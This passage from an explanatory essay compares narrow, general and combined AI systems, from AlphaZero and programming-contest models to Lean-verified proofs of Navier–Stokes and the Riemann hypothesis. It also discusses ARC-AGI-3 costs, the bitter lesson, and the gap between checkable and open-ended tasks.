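If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of solving a task, 100 attempts solve it 63% of the time and 500 attempts solve it more than 99% of the time. But a test contains tasks of varying difficulty. Suppose p is 10% for half of the tasks and 0.01% for the other half. Fifty attempts per task then solve about 50% of the test, and 5,000 attempts solve about 70%. A hundred times as much computation adds only 20 percentage points, because the easy tasks are already solved and the hard ones are still unlikely to be solved.

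Real models show a similar pattern when they reason for longer. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that their scores typically level off as thinking time increases. GPT-6 Astra's results, however, show that more thought per step does not always raise the total cost:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Harness that preserves reasoning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
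| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the standard harness, raising effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score and cut the cost by about a third. This is likely because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves. But Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort, and ARC Prize does not explain why.

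With the other harness, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. Even with no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points more than it did at maximum effort on the standard harness. Since Astra had little reasoning to preserve in that setting, most of the gain probably came from better access to earlier moves and observations. On the games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with this harness than with the standard one. Good memory can therefore replace much repeated computation.

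### Training cost and data compared with people

The price of an answer does not show how much computation went into training the model, and developers publish little about it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but does not report how long the training took or what it cost.

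As a rough comparison, a human brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. If each chip draws about one kilowatt, 100,000 chips use that much energy in just over three minutes. A training run that lasted weeks on those chips would use thousands of times as much energy as a person's first 30 years of learning. But the developer has to train the model only once and can then run any number of copies, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

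Language models also need far more text than people do. Someone who heard three words a second, day and night, for 30 years would hear fewer than 3 billion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, several thousand times as much. People also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, and they inherit the results of evolution, so a word count understates the information available to them.

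The same kind of model can therefore be much less efficient than a person during training but more efficient afterwards. Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the median person, after training on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. This fits Achille and Soatto's account, in which past experience shortens the search for new solutions. ARC-AGI-3 measures only learning during the game, so it cannot show how much of the earlier training was necessary.

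## Narrow systems, general systems and combinations compared

GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in few moves, but cost about ten times as much as paying a person. Another way to judge a general system is to compare it with software built for only one task. Here, general systems include learning methods that suit many tasks, such as those behind DeepMind's board-game programs, and single models that do many tasks, such as today's language models.

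### From AlphaGo to MuZero

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind then built a series of successors with less and less human knowledge in them:

| Program | Games | What DeepMind supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | Rules, hand-written features, about 160,000 human games | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | Rules | Beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 |
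| AlphaZero (2017) | Go, chess, shogi | Rules | Beat the leading program in each game |
| MuZero (2019) | The same three and 57 Atari video games | Legal moves in the current position | Matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly better in Go |

AlphaZero trains a network on its own games to estimate which moves are promising and who is winning, and a search uses those estimates to decide which continuations to examine. MuZero also has to learn how the game works. It turns the position into an internal state, predicts how each move would change that state, and searches through its own predictions.

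The later programs needed fewer chips or less search during play. AlphaGo used 48 of Google's AI chips against Lee, while AlphaGo Zero used four. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and its opponent Stockfish, a specialised engine, about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost six. But training took a lot of computation. AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, with 5,000 chips generating games.

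Later methods needed far less experience. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that averaged 194% of the human score on Atari games after two hours of play on each. The paper also describes Dreamer, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings.

All of these are general learners that produce narrow systems. For example, a copy of AlphaZero trained on chess cannot play Go. The developers of Stockfish, a specialised chess engine, added a small neural network in 2020, later dropped the hand-written rules for evaluating positions, and regained the lead in computer chess. The best chess player is therefore still a narrow program, but it now evaluates positions with a learned network.

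### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised and a general language model on the same contest problems. OpenAI started with its general model o1 and gave it extra training on programming to make o1-ioi, which it entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit:

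1. Split each problem into its subtasks and generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model write 256 test inputs, and group together the programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
3. Score the groups by a learned measure of quality and by how many tests their programs fail.
4. Submit up to 50 programs, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The later model o3 had no such procedure. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

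| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 points out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | – |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | – |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

o3's rating of 2724 on CodeForces, a contest website, put it ahead of 99.8% of the site's competitors. The threshold for an IOI gold medal was about 360 points.

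When OpenAI let o1-ioi submit all 10,000 programs, it scored 362.14, so it had written enough correct programs for a gold medal but could not identify them. Choosing 50 at random would have earned 156 points, and the engineers' selection procedure recovered only about a quarter of the difference between that and 362.14. In training, o3 had developed its own way to check its programs. It often wrote a slow but simple program for the same problem and compared its outputs with those of the fast one.

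The comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation, because OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation and on newer data, and nobody ran the engineers' procedure on o3. Specialised procedures still help weaker models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a similar cycle of generating many solutions, grouping them and ranking them to bring gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to a gold-medal score at IOI 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) adds specialised training and repeated correction for the 2025 and 2026 contests.

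### Where narrow systems came out ahead

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which biologists want to predict from the chain. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 known structures, and its designers also built in geometry and comparisons with related proteins. Meta's ESMFold (2022) used a more general method, a language model trained on protein sequences. It was up to 60 times faster on short proteins but less accurate. AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped much of the built-in geometry but is still a specialised network.

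A very small network briefly did better than most large ones on abstract puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million weights. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2 for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The network keeps a draft answer and working notes. It updates the notes six times, using the question, the draft and the old notes, and then revises the draft. Three such rounds make one improvement step, and there are up to 16 steps. The same two layers therefore run up to 336 times, which gives the effect of 672 layers with the weights of two. Training compares the draft with the right answer after every improvement step.

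It also learned to solve hard Sudoku puzzles from only 1,000 examples and got 87% of new ones right. The best Sudoku version had no attention layers, and adding them lowered accuracy to 75%. In a network this size, small design choices suited to one task can matter a great deal. An exact narrow method still does better than the learned one. A short conventional program that tries digits and backtracks solves every Sudoku, usually in a fraction of a second.

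The Tiny Recursive Model can do only the kind of task it has trained on. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) explains that such models train from scratch on the competition's tasks. The model's lead in accuracy did not last, since GPT-6.2 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-2 a year later. Specialised systems kept their price advantage for longer. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 a task, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 on a different set of hidden tasks.

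Plain search had a similar success on a preview of ARC-AGI-3 with six games and 52 levels. Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program that learns nothing. It divides the screen into single-coloured shapes, ranks them by how much they look like buttons, and maps every screen it has reached and every action that led there. It then takes the shortest route to an untried action.

With up to 96,000 actions per game, the program solved a median of 30 levels. On the three private games, with a limit of 4,000 actions each, it solved 10 levels, random play solved 6, and a system built on GPT-4.1 solved 5. But exhaustive mapping failed on levels with very many possible screens, and it would also fail in games with chance or hidden information.

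The later scoring rule for ARC-AGI-3 gives this approach almost no credit, because the program needs far more actions than people do. ARC Prize (2026) reported that, by June 2026, the top three entries in the open contest all ran small language models. The winning team, Tufa Labs, found that hand-made tools made its model worse, but the second-place entry kept a rule for clicking on small, rare-coloured, button-like shapes, very similar to the one in the search program.

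### A model that proposes and a program that checks

Much recent success comes from systems that combine a learned model with an exact check. The model proposes an answer or a step, the check rejects the bad ones, and the model tries again. DeepMind's AlphaProof does this for mathematics. Its verifier is Lean, a programming language in which people can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. AlphaProof works as follows:

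1. Someone writes the problem as a formal statement in Lean.
2. A language model suggests possible next steps. To prove that n² + n is always even, it might suggest treating even and odd n separately.
3. Lean applies the step if it is valid and returns what remains to be proved, here two smaller statements.
4. A search like AlphaZero's chooses which of the unfinished attempts to continue.
5. When nothing remains to be proved, the proof is complete, and the model trains on it.
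6. On a very hard problem, the model also generates variants, tries to prove those, and learns from the ones it solves.

DeepMind trained AlphaProof on about 80 million formal statements, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved.

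A year later DeepMind entered a general reasoning model, Gemini Deep Think, which solved five of the six problems without using Lean. The exams were different, so the scores are not directly comparable. The mathematician Eom Sang-il told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof is slow because it has to prove in Lean any theorem that Lean's library lacks, while Deep Think can cite it. He expected AlphaProof to speed up as the library grows.

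The check can also be a score. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve asks a language model for programs that construct mathematical objects, scores the objects, keeps the best tenth and asks for improvements, over tens of thousands of rounds. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said that an expert might have found any one of these results in a few months. The system's advantage was that it could work in many areas.

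### Refinement loops

*ARC Prize 2025* uses "refinement loop" to mean any process that repeatedly turns one program into a slightly better one, guided by feedback on the task. In AlphaEvolve the program is computer code, but it can also be a set of instructions in English or the weights of a neural network.

CompressARC is a network with 76,000 weights that starts from random weights on each puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone and searches for the shortest description of it. This roughly resembles Solomonoff's method, but it is practical because it uses gradient descent instead of searching through all programs. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

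Loops built around commercial models raise accuracy but are expensive to run. A loop built by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but multiplied the cost per task by 38. A model can also loop within its own reasoning. On one easy puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro generated 96 reasoning tokens, while the Deep Think version generated 138,000, with many revisions to earlier ideas.

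The quality of the feedback limits what a loop can achieve. In Lean, an accepted proof is correct. An ARC puzzle, however, supplies only about three worked examples, so a program can fit all of them and still get the test grid wrong. More rounds of checking against the same examples would not reveal the mistake.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Propose-and-verify systems had their greatest success in mathematics. In May 2026, The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* described an agent that proposed proofs, checked them in Lean and settled nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that OpenAI's models then resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May and the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and that OpenAI released 706 significant results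 at once in October. It also reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem was whether a smooth flow can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI set about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model to work on it, and the copies exchanged almost 5 million messages. After 88 hours they had a proof that a smooth flow can develop such a point, and another model translated the proof into Lean in another 17 hours. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

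The agents relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, which combines an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that is not well-behaved. The missing step was to keep the force on the fluid smooth.

The Riemann proof also combined human and machine work. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a failed attempt in August that still raised the share of the relevant points known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The successful work took about six weeks in October and November. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he chose the general line of attack and a simpler setting to imitate. He says Claude then supplied dozens of surprising ideas and "far outpaced" him near the end.

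The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted it in about 3 minutes and another in about 28. People also had to confirm that the formal statement matched the hypothesis and that the proof assumed nothing extra. The Lean community did this within a day.

### How much of this is search

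Suppose that a proof has 1,000 steps, that each step has ten possible moves, and that only one of them leads to the goal. A system that finds out only at the end whether it succeeded needs this many attempts on average:

| Chance of proposing the right move at each step | Expected attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% (blind choice) | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 90% | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 99% | about 23,000 |
| 99.9% | about 3 |

Lean confirms that a step is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof. The system therefore has to learn which steps make progress, just as AlphaZero has to learn who is winning. If Lean could also identify the right step immediately, even blind guessing would work, because 1,000 steps would take only about 10,000 tries.

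Money can replace only a little of that knowledge. A budget of $4 million buys about 22 more doublings of the search than a budget of $1, while improving the guesses from 90% to 99% in the example is worth about 138 doublings. By this estimate, and in line with Achille and Soatto's theorem, the 2026 proofs relied mostly on good guesses, and search made up for the remaining errors.

The calculation does not show where the good guesses came from. The models learned from centuries of human mathematics and from practice on problems with checkable answers, and people also supplied a promising direction in both of the largest cases. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power he used, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how much that proof relied on search.

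Unlike AlphaProof, the models were general, and they worked in many branches of mathematics. This is good evidence of broad learning within mathematics. Understanding AI leaves open whether the same ability extends to subjects without a proof checker.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why general methods tend to win. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, argues that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first but later holds the programs back. Methods that can use more computation then overtake them as computing gets cheaper. He names two such methods, search and learning. His examples include chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

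DeepMind's game programs fit this pattern closely, and so does o3's victory over o1-ioi. The Tiny Recursive Model and the graph search also fit, since general models caught up with each within about a year. Stockfish fits only if Sutton's lesson is about methods, because it is a narrow program that improved by replacing human rules with learning. Sutton's own chess example, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran on special hardware.

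Protein folding is harder to reconcile with Sutton's lesson, because computing gets cheaper every year but each new protein structure still requires laboratory work. A learner with limited data benefits from a strong inductive bias, as the simple rules of human judgement showed. AlphaZero did not have this limit, because it could generate as many chess games as it needed and use the rules to determine who had won. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks for which problems the lesson holds. The cases here suggest that it holds best where computation can produce both the training data and the feedback.

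The strongest systems also still use some human knowledge. Lean's core is a small program that people wrote from the rules of logic, and it would lose its value if it were a learned approximation. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions, such as treating a shape the same way wherever it appears in an image.

### General ability as a set of services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different route to generality in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected it to come from many services, each with a limited task, rather than from a single agent that does everything. Some of these services would develop new ones. A user who wanted a new medicine might use one service for protein shapes, another for chemistry and another for planning trials.

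The working systems of 2026 partly match this description. In the Navier–Stokes project, one model found the proof, another formalised it and Lean checked it. Harnesses also connect a model to separate tools for memory and running code. Exact tools and AlphaFold remain useful because they do their own jobs more reliably or with less computation than a general model does.

But one kind of component did the largest share of the work. The 10,000 agents were copies of a single general model, differentiated by their instructions and messages. In the contests, o3 did by itself what OpenAI's engineers had divided among separate stages for o1-ioi. Drexler was right that a capable system can be an organisation of parts, but the evidence so far does not support the idea that the parts have to be narrow. Van Rooij and colleagues' point about joining models also applies, because something has to choose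 which service to use and check whether its answer fits the rest.

### Tasks without a verifier

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that models improve fastest where a computer can check the result, because training can then reward correct answers automatically. The Decoder summarises his view in *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

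Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The experimenters gave the research question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

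The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers received clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested ideas on small artificial data sets and spent less than half their budget. Automated reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the research. A second test with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

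The result shows that a critic is less useful than a verifier. A rejected Lean step identifies exactly what failed, while a comment that the evidence is weak leaves open what to do about it. Extra computation also went unused, so allowing more would not have solved the problem.

Two papers are a small sample, however, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. The models were several months older than those that proved the Riemann hypothesis. One round of tests can establish a gap between two kinds of task, but not that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

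The Riemann proof is a more recent example of the same gap. Lean could check whether each step was valid, but no program could check whether a reader would understand the proof. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but the result ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objected that the proof does not answer "why?".
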